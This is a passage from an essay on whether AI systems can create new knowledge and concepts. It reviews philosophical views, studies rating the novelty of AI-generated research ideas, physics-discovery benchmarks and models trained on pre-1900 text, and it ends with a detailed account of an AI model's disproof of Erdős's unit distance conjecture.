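Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly do this second part if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might also notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, conflicted with the theory of electromagnetic fields. But he argues that it could not come up with the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, because it has only text, whereas Einstein simulated a physical experience. He proposes giving AI systems interactive simulators, in which a system could cut the lift's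 cable and see what happened.

This history supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Language models routinely perform ordinary abduction, which is reasoning from a result to its cause. For example, they read an error message and guess which line of code caused it. Zahavy's definition also covers inventing new rules, and that is the only part models could lack. But he accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden rule from two to five examples, tests the leap to an explanation. His case therefore depends on the physical simulation that comes before the leap.

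It is not clear that a system would need a simulator. Physicists had written down centuries earlier that all bodies fall alike, and a few sentences can describe Einstein's lift thought experiment. A simulator would show dropped objects behaving the same way in both of the experiment's settings, but somebody would still have to decide that this was a law of nature and not a coincidence. The lack of an error signal is a problem only for this first step, because Einstein had error signals later. By the summer of 1915 he knew that his draft theory got Mercury's orbit wrong, and that November he found that his revised equations got it right.

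Zahavy argues from one historical case and ran no experiment. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes a possible experiment. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks whether a model given only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. The expected answer for today's models is "probably not". There is also little agreement on how well language models perform abduction in general. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, call this ability poorly understood and introduce a test for it.

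### New knowledge without new concepts

The blogger Andy Masley thinks AI can obviously create new knowledge, using a traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. For example, he asked Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. Claude answered roughly half a billion and gave its sources. The answer appears to be true, and probably nobody had believed it before. Masley points out that two Google searches would have been enough to work it out.

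Masley's argument works, but it proves little about AI, because a pocket calculator that multiplies two random 20-digit numbers will almost certainly give its user a justified true belief that nobody has ever held. Deutsch doesn't count arithmetic as creating knowledge. He told Sana that adding 357 to 753 is "mindless" because it only applies knowledge that people already have. He also follows Popper in treating knowledge as conjecture that has survived criticism, so he doesn't think justification makes a belief knowledge. Deutsch and Masley could therefore agree on every fact about the toast and still disagree about whether Claude had created knowledge.

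Masley suspects that people who deny AI can create knowledge really mean that it can't create concepts, and he nearly agrees with that claim. He finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had hinted at them, so he thinks there is a good chance that language models will not lead to AGI. A reader replied that people may not have invented negative numbers without earlier hints either, since the idea developed in pieces over a long time and its origins before the first Chinese texts are unclear.

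### Training against the world

Whether a model can go beyond what people know may depend on who or what grades its work. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes models trained on human judgement from models trained on answers checked against the world. The first kind mostly share existing knowledge, because training can't favour a brilliant answer over a merely plausible one if human raters can't tell them apart. Such a model can still do somewhat better than each of its teachers by averaging out their mistakes, except for mistakes they all make. For example, if three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time.

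Models of the second kind are rewarded according to an objective test, such as whether a program can verify a proof or how fast code runs. Cunningham's examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite an algorithm repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres and new algorithms that beat the previous best.

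A checker of this kind supplies much of the criticism that Popper's account calls for. When a proof verifier grades the model, the model must first produce an attempt, which the verifier accepts only if every step follows. Neither the model nor its developers can overrule the result, and the verifier can accept a proof that everybody expected to fail. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that were accepted.

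Deutsch accepts that a blind process can create knowledge, because he thinks evolution does. Mutations vary genes at random, and natural selection removes the failures. *What Breadth Reaches*, an essay by Stafiniak and the AI model Claude, argues that ordinary training should then count too, because it varies a network's weights and keeps the changes that reduce error. The result is also hard to vary, in the sense that disturbing the weights makes the network worse. The essay also replies on Deutsch's behalf that criticism has to be aimed at explanations, whereas training scores only the output.

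The training procedure calculates which way to move each weight, which also weakens their comparison, since they describe these changes as at least as blind as mutations. Training by reward resembles evolution more closely, because the model produces a whole attempt before anything judges it. A reasoning model may write down an idea, find a flaw in it and try another before it answers. That looks like criticism of an explanation, although the reward still depends on the final answer.

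A checker can only select from what the model proposes, however good the checker is. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 50,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, but if one in a trillion succeeds, the chance that 50,000 attempts include one is about 1 in 20 million. Training on easier problems can raise the odds step by step, as evolution does, if those problems lead towards the hard one. Zahavy in effect objects that no easier problems led towards general relativity.

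Checkers are also much better at judging answers than concepts. A proof verifier can confirm a theorem about infinite sets but can't assess whether Cantor's way of comparing them was worth having. In science, a better theory can score worse at first. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, notes that Copernicus's model, with the planets moving in circles around the Sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. A system rewarded for accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model. Patel, in *Michael Nielsen*, recounts that the Athenians dismissed an earlier Sun-centred theory because it implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838, some 2,000 years later. Until such evidence arrives, scientists have to use their judgement to keep such theories in play, and a developer who used that judgement as the reward would again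 be training on human opinion.

AlphaZero's self-taught chess suggests that a concept can still emerge as a by-product of training on results. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a summary of an extract from a book by Grace Huckins, describes how the DeepMind researcher Been Kim searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people. She checked that a weaker network could learn them, then showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts. This is fairly good evidence that a trained network can form a concept nobody had before, at least in a game with fixed rules and a quick, certain result.

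If training against the world produces new knowledge, its owners have a reason to keep it private. In Cunningham's simple economic model, everyone makes the same product, and whoever knows the best method hires everyone else. Suppose 101 people each work for an hour, and the best method makes one unit per hour while the second best makes half a unit. Together they make 101 units, and the owner of the best method keeps 50 as profit. If one other person learns the method, output stays the same but the profit falls to zero. Cunningham therefore expects developers to use new knowledge themselves or license it to partners, rather than sell everyone access to the system that produces it.

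### Whether recombination can be new

According to *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post inspired by Deutsch, language models only remix what is in their training text, while people create explanations that no past data contained. This claim is hard to assess without specifying what counts as a part, because everything is a remix if the parts are small enough. Every English book rearranges 26 letters, and every proof in a given formal system rearranges its axioms and rules.

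The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as Libby did when he applied nuclear physics to archaeology. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted way of thinking, as Le Verrier did when he used existing mechanics to locate Neptune. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. One of her examples is August Kekulé, who explained benzene by closing a chain of carbon atoms into a ring when chemists thought only of open chains.

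Few human discoveries would count as new if they could not be made from old parts. General relativity is the sceptics' favourite example, yet Einstein got the mathematics of curvature from Bernhard Riemann through Grossmann, the description of matter and energy from Max von Laue, and the model of a field theory from James Clerk Maxwell. Even the equivalence principle joined two familiar facts, that all bodies fall alike and that things in an accelerating vehicle seem to be pulled backwards. The theory was both a combination and a transformation. Albergotti describes Hassabis's neuroscience research, which suggests that human imagination recombines pieces of memory.

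People also seem to apply a stricter standard to machines. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, the model used approaches mathematicians already knew, but a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

Kepler's work shows how far recombining ideas can go when the results can be checked against observations. Six planets were known in his time, with five gaps between their orbits, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube. Kepler proposed that the solids fitted into the gaps, a theory he found beautiful but that turned out to be false, as recounted in Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao. In one section of the interview, Kepler is called a "high temperature LLM", after the setting that makes a model's output more random.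 He later tested other ideas against accurate observations until he found his laws of planetary motion.

The objection is more plausible if it is about how far a model's ideas can get from existing ones, rather than whether they are made of existing parts. Present systems may combine and explore ideas well but never transform them, because training makes distant ideas too improbable. Masley's doubt about negative numbers is an objection of this kind, and evidence could refute it, unlike the complaint about remixing.

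### What would count against each view

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, as in the case of AlphaEvolve. Cunningham says it creates knowledge because it beat the best known solutions, while Zahavy says it optimizes within a fixed framework. Both descriptions are correct, since AlphaEvolve produced new results and methods but did not choose a new way to pose the questions.

The factual dispute is about whether a trained model can create new concepts and explanations, and the sceptics also disagree with each other. Zahavy thinks a model with the right kind of simulator might do so. Deutsch thinks nobody will build a program that can do this without first understanding what creativity is.

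| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deutsch: learning patterns does not create explanations | A trained system finds a hard-to-vary explanation that nobody had, while people still lack a theory of general intelligence |
| Zahavy: a model trained on text cannot invent the axioms of a new physical theory | Such a model, with no physical simulator, proposes a principle as original as Einstein's |
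| Masley: new knowledge is easy, but radically new concepts may be out of reach | Almost nothing could refute the first half; a useful concept with no precedent in the training data would refute the second |
| Cunningham: training against the world can pass the limits of human knowledge | Systems trained this way keep stalling at the best human solutions, even where a checker would reward better ones |

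In most of these tests, it is hard to prove that an idea was new to the model. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that claims of discovery by language models fail Popper's requirement that scientific claims be refutable. Outsiders can't search the training data for earlier versions of an idea. Developers keep updating the models, so nobody can repeat the result. Reports also often leave out what the human users contributed.

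The same gap makes the sceptics' position hard to refute. Whatever a model produces, they can reply that something similar must have been in its training data, and nobody can check. That reply is a bad explanation by Deutsch's standard, because it would fit any discovery equally well. Researchers can test it by training a model only on texts written before a discovery and seeing whether the model can make that discovery.

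## Controlled tests of whether AI ideas are new

Some researchers have tested whether AI ideas are new by asking experts to rate the ideas or to look for papers they may have come from. Others have given models problems whose answers don't appear in any text, or trained models only on old books.

### Ideas rated before and after experts tried them

The first large comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a model from 2024. It compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, which take few resources to test. For every human proposal, the system wrote one on the same topic. It searched for related papers, produced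 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

Si and colleagues then had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling AI proposals from human ones. In the main study, 79 researchers reviewed the ideas blind and scored them from 1 to 10. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for AI ideas and 4.68 for human ones.

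The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with 56 per cent of those choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72 per cent at a major AI conference, where reviewers could see experimental results.

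In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave reviewers experimental results to judge. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the earlier study, without saying whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers blind.

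| Average score (1–10) | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers' scores for AI ideas fell significantly further than those for human ideas on all four measures once the ideas were carried out. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Some AI proposals included work that would have been expensive to do, which may have contributed to the drop. Six of them called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but the result held when those six were excluded. A bigger reason seems to be that reviewers of a plan tended to assume the method would work, whereas reviewers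 of a paper could see when it didn't.

The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether anyone has had the idea before. Perhaps the first reviewers were partly rating how original a proposal sounded.

Nobody appears to have repeated the execution study with a current model, but doing so may soon be cheap. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes software that carries out hundreds of AI-written ideas in parallel. In one setting, it ran over 90 per cent of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models, though the share that improved anything may be much lower.

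### Hunting for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the originals. The documents were 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' method, four examples from Si and colleagues' 2024 paper, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if it took a large part of its method from two or three.

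Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the earlier papers, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24 per cent. The figure is 36 per cent if it includes the cases in which those researchers could not be reached. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

One of the copied documents, an example from the 2024 study, proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its "resonance graph" was the weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how similar the answers are to one another) from a 2023 paper. The study's reviewers had missed this, which suggests that blind ratings of novelty partly measure how well an idea's source is hidden.

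Experts who expect plagiarism may also find too much of it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the score by two points or more, and the published figures include those corrections. A more serious weakness is that nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way. People also reinvent and borrow ideas, so the study shows that AI proposals often contained copied ideas, but not that copying was more common in them than in researchers' proposals.

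Automatic checks are no substitute for experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Of the checks that had to search for the source, the best caught 68.5 per cent. Newer checks catch more but raise many false alarms. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), all but two of the checks caught at least 338 of 380 disguised proposals, but most of them still rejected proposals after the researchers removed the source from the papers being searched. A stricter rule caught all 380 but still rejected 197 of them once the source was gone.

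Expert ratings of newer systems have the same weakness as the 2024 study. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), experts gave the better systems, including one based on Gemini 3 Pro, 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, but nobody checked those plans for plagiarism.

### Newer models against published research

Another way to judge a model's ideas is to compare them with what researchers went on to do. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) took 77 of the most prominent papers at a 2025 AI conference, gave models the earlier papers each one built on, and asked for ten ideas for each. Claude Opus 4 produced an idea that matched the real paper in 43 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 39 per cent. This is impressive, but the models had a large hint, because choosing which earlier papers to combine is often much of the discovery. In addition, another AI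 model decided what counted as a match.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions from GPT-5.5 with questions from real papers. Two experts judged 50 pairs. One found the paper's question less obvious in 78 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.5's in 14 per cent. For the other expert, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. AI judges rated GPT-5.5's questions as highly novel, and their agreement with the experts was as low as 22 per cent. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) reports a study by Jiang in which ideas that AI judges rated as more novel tended to fare worse in hindsight. Studies that rely on AI judges are therefore poor evidence that AI ideas are new.

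The most direct evidence about recombination comes from *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026). The researchers checked 20 ideas from automated research systems by hand and found that 17 combined elements of the papers the system had been given, whereas the corresponding human ideas did not. GPT-6 Astra then classified all the systems' ideas and put 78.4 per cent in this group. Current systems therefore seem to rely on recombination more than people do, at least in AI research. But this doesn't settle whether their ideas are new understanding, as the example of radiocarbon dating shows.

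### Laws of invented worlds

Researchers can rule out copying more firmly by setting problems whose answers they have invented. NewtonBench, an early test of this kind, altered familiar laws, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 30 per cent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, but criticises such tests for giving the agent most of the structure of the problem.

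Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds with stranger physics, including invisible particles, extra dimensions and a force that repeatedly reverses direction. An agent releases test particles, sees where they go, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10 per cent and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Another AI model scores the explanation using a marking scheme written by people.

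Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds with one attempt and 50 per cent with five. GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' motion more accurately but passed only 22 per cent with one attempt and 36 per cent with five. It tended to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, without reconsidering what kind of law was needed. Both models did worst in worlds with hidden structure.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory contributes to models' discovery of scientific laws. They took 118 scientific problems with published formulas, added new terms to a formula for each, and let models run experiments in a simulator that followed the altered formula. They also asked models to write down the published formulas without seeing any data. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, and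 none did for 46.

Memory helped the models find the published part of a law. They recovered it in 92 per cent of cases for the 11 familiar formulas and 61 per cent for the 46 obscure ones. But memory made almost no difference to finding the whole law, including the new terms. The models did this in 12 to 13 per cent of cases for both familiar and obscure formulas. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. GPT-4o-mini never found a whole law, while GPT-6 found 42 per cent of all the laws and 39 per cent of the obscure ones.

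Huang and colleagues also gave the models real data. On the 46 problems with obscure formulas, GPT-6's formula fitted unseen data better than the best published one 59 per cent of the time. This is closer to a new result than success in an invented world. But a formula that fits better isn't always a better law, and one model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

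Knowing the real law may even make an altered one harder to find. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered versions of 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Only the exact formula counted as correct. When the models chose their own experiments, the best model found 16.7 per cent of the altered recent relations but 1.7 per cent of the altered classical laws. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' familiarity with the classical laws kept them from accepting the altered versions. The changes to the classical laws may also have been harder to detect.

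Agents do badly when they have to decide what to investigate. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), they also had to build their own apparatus. GPT-6 Astra had a discovery rate of 16.7 per cent, and the other 11 models discovered nothing. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct laws in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but never with enough evidence to support them.

*Unsatz* (November 2026) reports the highest recent scores. It tests whether agents can make discoveries without being given an assumed form for the answer (an ansatz). GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Budget use doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek and Kimi used nearly as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra but solved about a third as many worlds.

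We can't infer a trend from these scores, because the tests give agents different amounts of help. But the scores are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat laws they have read. The best agents also do much better than the networks that learned to predict orbits without finding Newton's law, probably in part because the agents can run experiments and write programs.

The tests are less informative about new concepts. Their designers built the worlds from ideas that physicists already have, such as hidden matter, so an agent only needs to recognize that an idea applies, not invent it. Even recognizing this can be hard. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed four of five trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none. In two trials, Gemini did not arrive at impetus (the medieval idea that a thrown object carries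 something that keeps it moving) or any substitute, so it predicted that an arrow would drop straight to the ground.

### Models that have read only old books

To test whether a model can invent a concept, researchers need a model whose training data doesn't include it. Hassabis proposed such a test for general relativity in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the training data cutoff as 1911, four years before Einstein finished the theory.

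Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a model with Hassabis's cutoff could have read about the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take, and would mainly have to find the equations. A cutoff of 1906 would better test whether a model can take that step itself.

The models people have built so far are small. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. That cutoff is far too late to test whether the model could come up with relativity on its own.

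Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a more direct attempt at rediscovery. It has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of old books and newspapers. A related model of the same size, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens published before 1905. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* cites estimates that GPT-4 has over a trillion weights, which would make GPT-4 at least 300 times larger than GPT-1900.

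Hla trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts. He then used rewards to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The model's task was easier than the one physicists faced in 1900, because Hla already knew which observations had overturned the old physics. Planck and Einstein had to work out which of many puzzles mattered.

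None of these models has derived general relativity, but they are too small for this to be much evidence about what a frontier-sized model could do with the same books.

Later knowledge is also hard to keep out of the training data. In notes on a cleaned version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla states that the standard model's data included some text from after 1900. Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained on physics texts written up to 1905. Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900, so those texts could have described the idea the model was supposed to discover.

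*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that Talkie's developers used conventional text-recognition software to transcribe old documents because AI-based software sometimes inserts modern facts. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work, because its answers can still reflect later knowledge.

After training, developers also test for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with questions about 2,344 dated historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. Levine and colleagues measured the probability Talkie assigned to descriptions of historical events. The probability fell for events after the cutoff, as expected if no information about them had leaked into the training data, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

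This evidence is weaker than it seems. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applied a similar test to models of classical Chinese and found that prediction error rose for events after 1840, even in a model trained on the history used in the test. Later events can apparently be harder to predict because of their language and subject matter, even when a model has read about them.

Even if every book in a collection is dated correctly, the collection could still contain a hint. In a forum discussion under a comment by eqmvii, the user gwern pointed out that people may have preserved and scanned some documents because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. A model's training data would then include fewer of the dead ends that distracted physicists at the time.

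Much larger models can be tested in a similar way on laws published after their training data ended. Zhao and colleagues gave nine current models a few observations for each of the unaltered laws in their study. On average, the models found the exact formula for 21 per cent of these newer laws, compared with 59 per cent of the classical ones. They can thus sometimes find a law without having seen it in training, although the newer laws are far more modest than general relativity and the models were given the names of the quantities involved.

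### Why rare ideas escape these tests

Experts can compare 50 proposals with the papers they know, and 43 projects are enough to reveal a large fall in ratings. These methods work well for judging typical ideas, but an agent seeking a decisive advantage would depend on its exceptional ones. If one AI idea in 10,000 were as valuable as radiocarbon dating, a study of 49 randomly chosen ideas would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such an idea.

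A larger sample would help only if the ideas in it differed from one another. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi also found that the titles of AI proposals covered a narrower range than those of human papers.

Someone would then have to recognize the valuable idea. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose among five of its own laws, 60 per cent of the time it chose one even though another was at least as good in both fit and scientific validity and better in one of them. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually submitted a law that fitted nearly as well as the best they had considered, but they could check their laws against data. That may not be possible at first for a radically new concept, and reviewers who barely agree about ordinary ideas are unlikely to agree about it. For rare, major ideas, AI systems' record of discoveries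 is better evidence than an average rating.

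## What AI systems have discovered, and how new it was

The first famous claim in that record was mistaken. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks about a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked that GPT-5 had "solved" one of them by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then posted that the model had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems.

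Futurism's *Do the Math* reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found old papers containing the solutions, and the website listed the problems as open only because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. Weil deleted the post. The ten solutions were not new at any level, although finding them was useful.

Over the following months AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the website's solved list, still mostly by finding old papers. But in many cases a model combined known theorems into a proof that nobody had written down. These results were new but often small. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* notes that several of the solutions from early 2026, some by people and some by AI, were no harder than challenging homework. Bloom worried that mathematicians were starting to dismiss all of Erdős's problems as trivial, so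 in April 2026 he published a list of ten that were not. An AI system solved one of them about a month later.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

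Erdős found a better way to use the grid, which is to count a longer distance and then shrink everything until that distance is one unit. Points a knight's move apart on a chessboard are √5 squares apart, so each point has eight neighbours at that distance. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1² + 8² and 4² + 7²). Since 65 = 5 × 13, multiplying by the next suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbours again, to 32. But every extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger. Erdős worked out that the number of pairs grows like

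n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent gets closer and closer to 1.

He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs would stay below n to that power once n was large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

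Mathematicians had good reasons to believe Erdős. Nobody had improved on his grid in almost 80 years, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved that grids are almost the best arrangement for a closely related problem, which asks how few different distances there can be between n points. Erdős's conjecture would have implied a similar result. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that he took this as a sign that the conjecture was true and never thought of trying to disprove it.

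OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved it. The model wrote the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used an AI tool to improve the presentation.

The disproof treats each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. If a and b must be whole numbers, the only such differences are 1, −1, i and −i, but allowing fractions gives more. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Each prime that factorizes this way adds new directions in which every point can have another point one unit away.

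Erdős in effect used more and more primes within this one number system. OpenAI's model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, which contain certain irrational numbers as well as i. The same prime breaks into more factors in a larger system. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues uses only the prime 101. If specifying a number in the system takes 2f fractions, 101 breaks into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a fixed number of choices, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f.

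The numbers in a larger system are packed infinitely densely in the plane, so one can't simply take all those in some region. The proof places them in a space of 2f dimensions, where they form a regular lattice, keeps the lattice points in a bounded region and projects those onto a plane. Suppose this leaves A^f points, each with about b^f neighbours one unit away. Writing n for A^f, the number of pairs is about

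½ × A^f × b^f = ½ × n^(1 + ln b/ln A).

The exponent exceeds 1 by the same amount however large f becomes, which contradicts the conjecture.

This works only if b stays above 1 after some losses. For instance, many combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number, and the lattice can become sparser as the system grows. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of number systems in which these losses stay small enough to keep b above 1. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build one.

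Nearly every other part also came from earlier work, which Sawin (2026) traces in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to count combinations of factors. Several people had built high-dimensional lattices from the same series of number systems, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split completely in that series. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane.

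Will Sawin also explains why people could easily miss this step. Taking more and more points from any single larger number system gives exactly Erdős's formula again, which makes the choice of system look irrelevant. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the system grow, but he found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail.

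The improvement was tiny at first. In the simplified proof the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of points would have to grow by a factor of about 2^(1.6 × 10³⁷) for the typical point to have twice as many neighbours. Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014 before the end of May, which reduces that factor to about 2 × 10²¹. People who understood the idea could therefore improve the result enormously within days.

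### Why both sides cite it

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. But he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he had first thought it had proved the conjecture. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea.

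Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints can be written in k bits, an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities, so ten bits of hints would save at most about a thousand attempts. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, which he got from Sawin, would be to try a series of ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof.

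This supports the sceptics, as does Bubeck's remark in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, believes the experts who studied the solution would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

However, she adds that nobody had a particular reason to bring them together or make them look. Bloom says it would have taken a good mathematician who worked seriously on the problem, tried to disprove it despite Erdős's opinion, was willing to spend a long time on other number systems, and knew the relevant theory well enough to finish. The model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample. Arul Shankar, another mathematician who studied the proof, thinks it demonstrates that models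 can have "original ingenious ideas". Tsimerman warns that proofs always look obvious once they are complete.

Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. He suspects that some well-known problems stay open because specialists share a mistaken belief or don't know the right neighbouring field. A system that was trained on writing from every field and tries approaches that are unlikely to work would have an advantage on such problems.

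The disproof is therefore a new result and a new method, made almost entirely by recombining existing ideas. It introduced no new concept of the kind Cantor introduced when he compared infinite sets. Bloom thinks people have learned from it that deep number theory has more to offer discrete geometry than they suspected, but he notes that it brought none of the new geometric tools they had hoped to get from a proof.

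The discovery was also within reach of a public model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem after OpenAI's announcement, without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the agents carried forward partial results and failed attempts, and produced a 22-page draft built around the same central idea. The researchers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, which removed much of the risk. Still, a company that had kept this discovery secret could not have counted on being the only one to know it for long.

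### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

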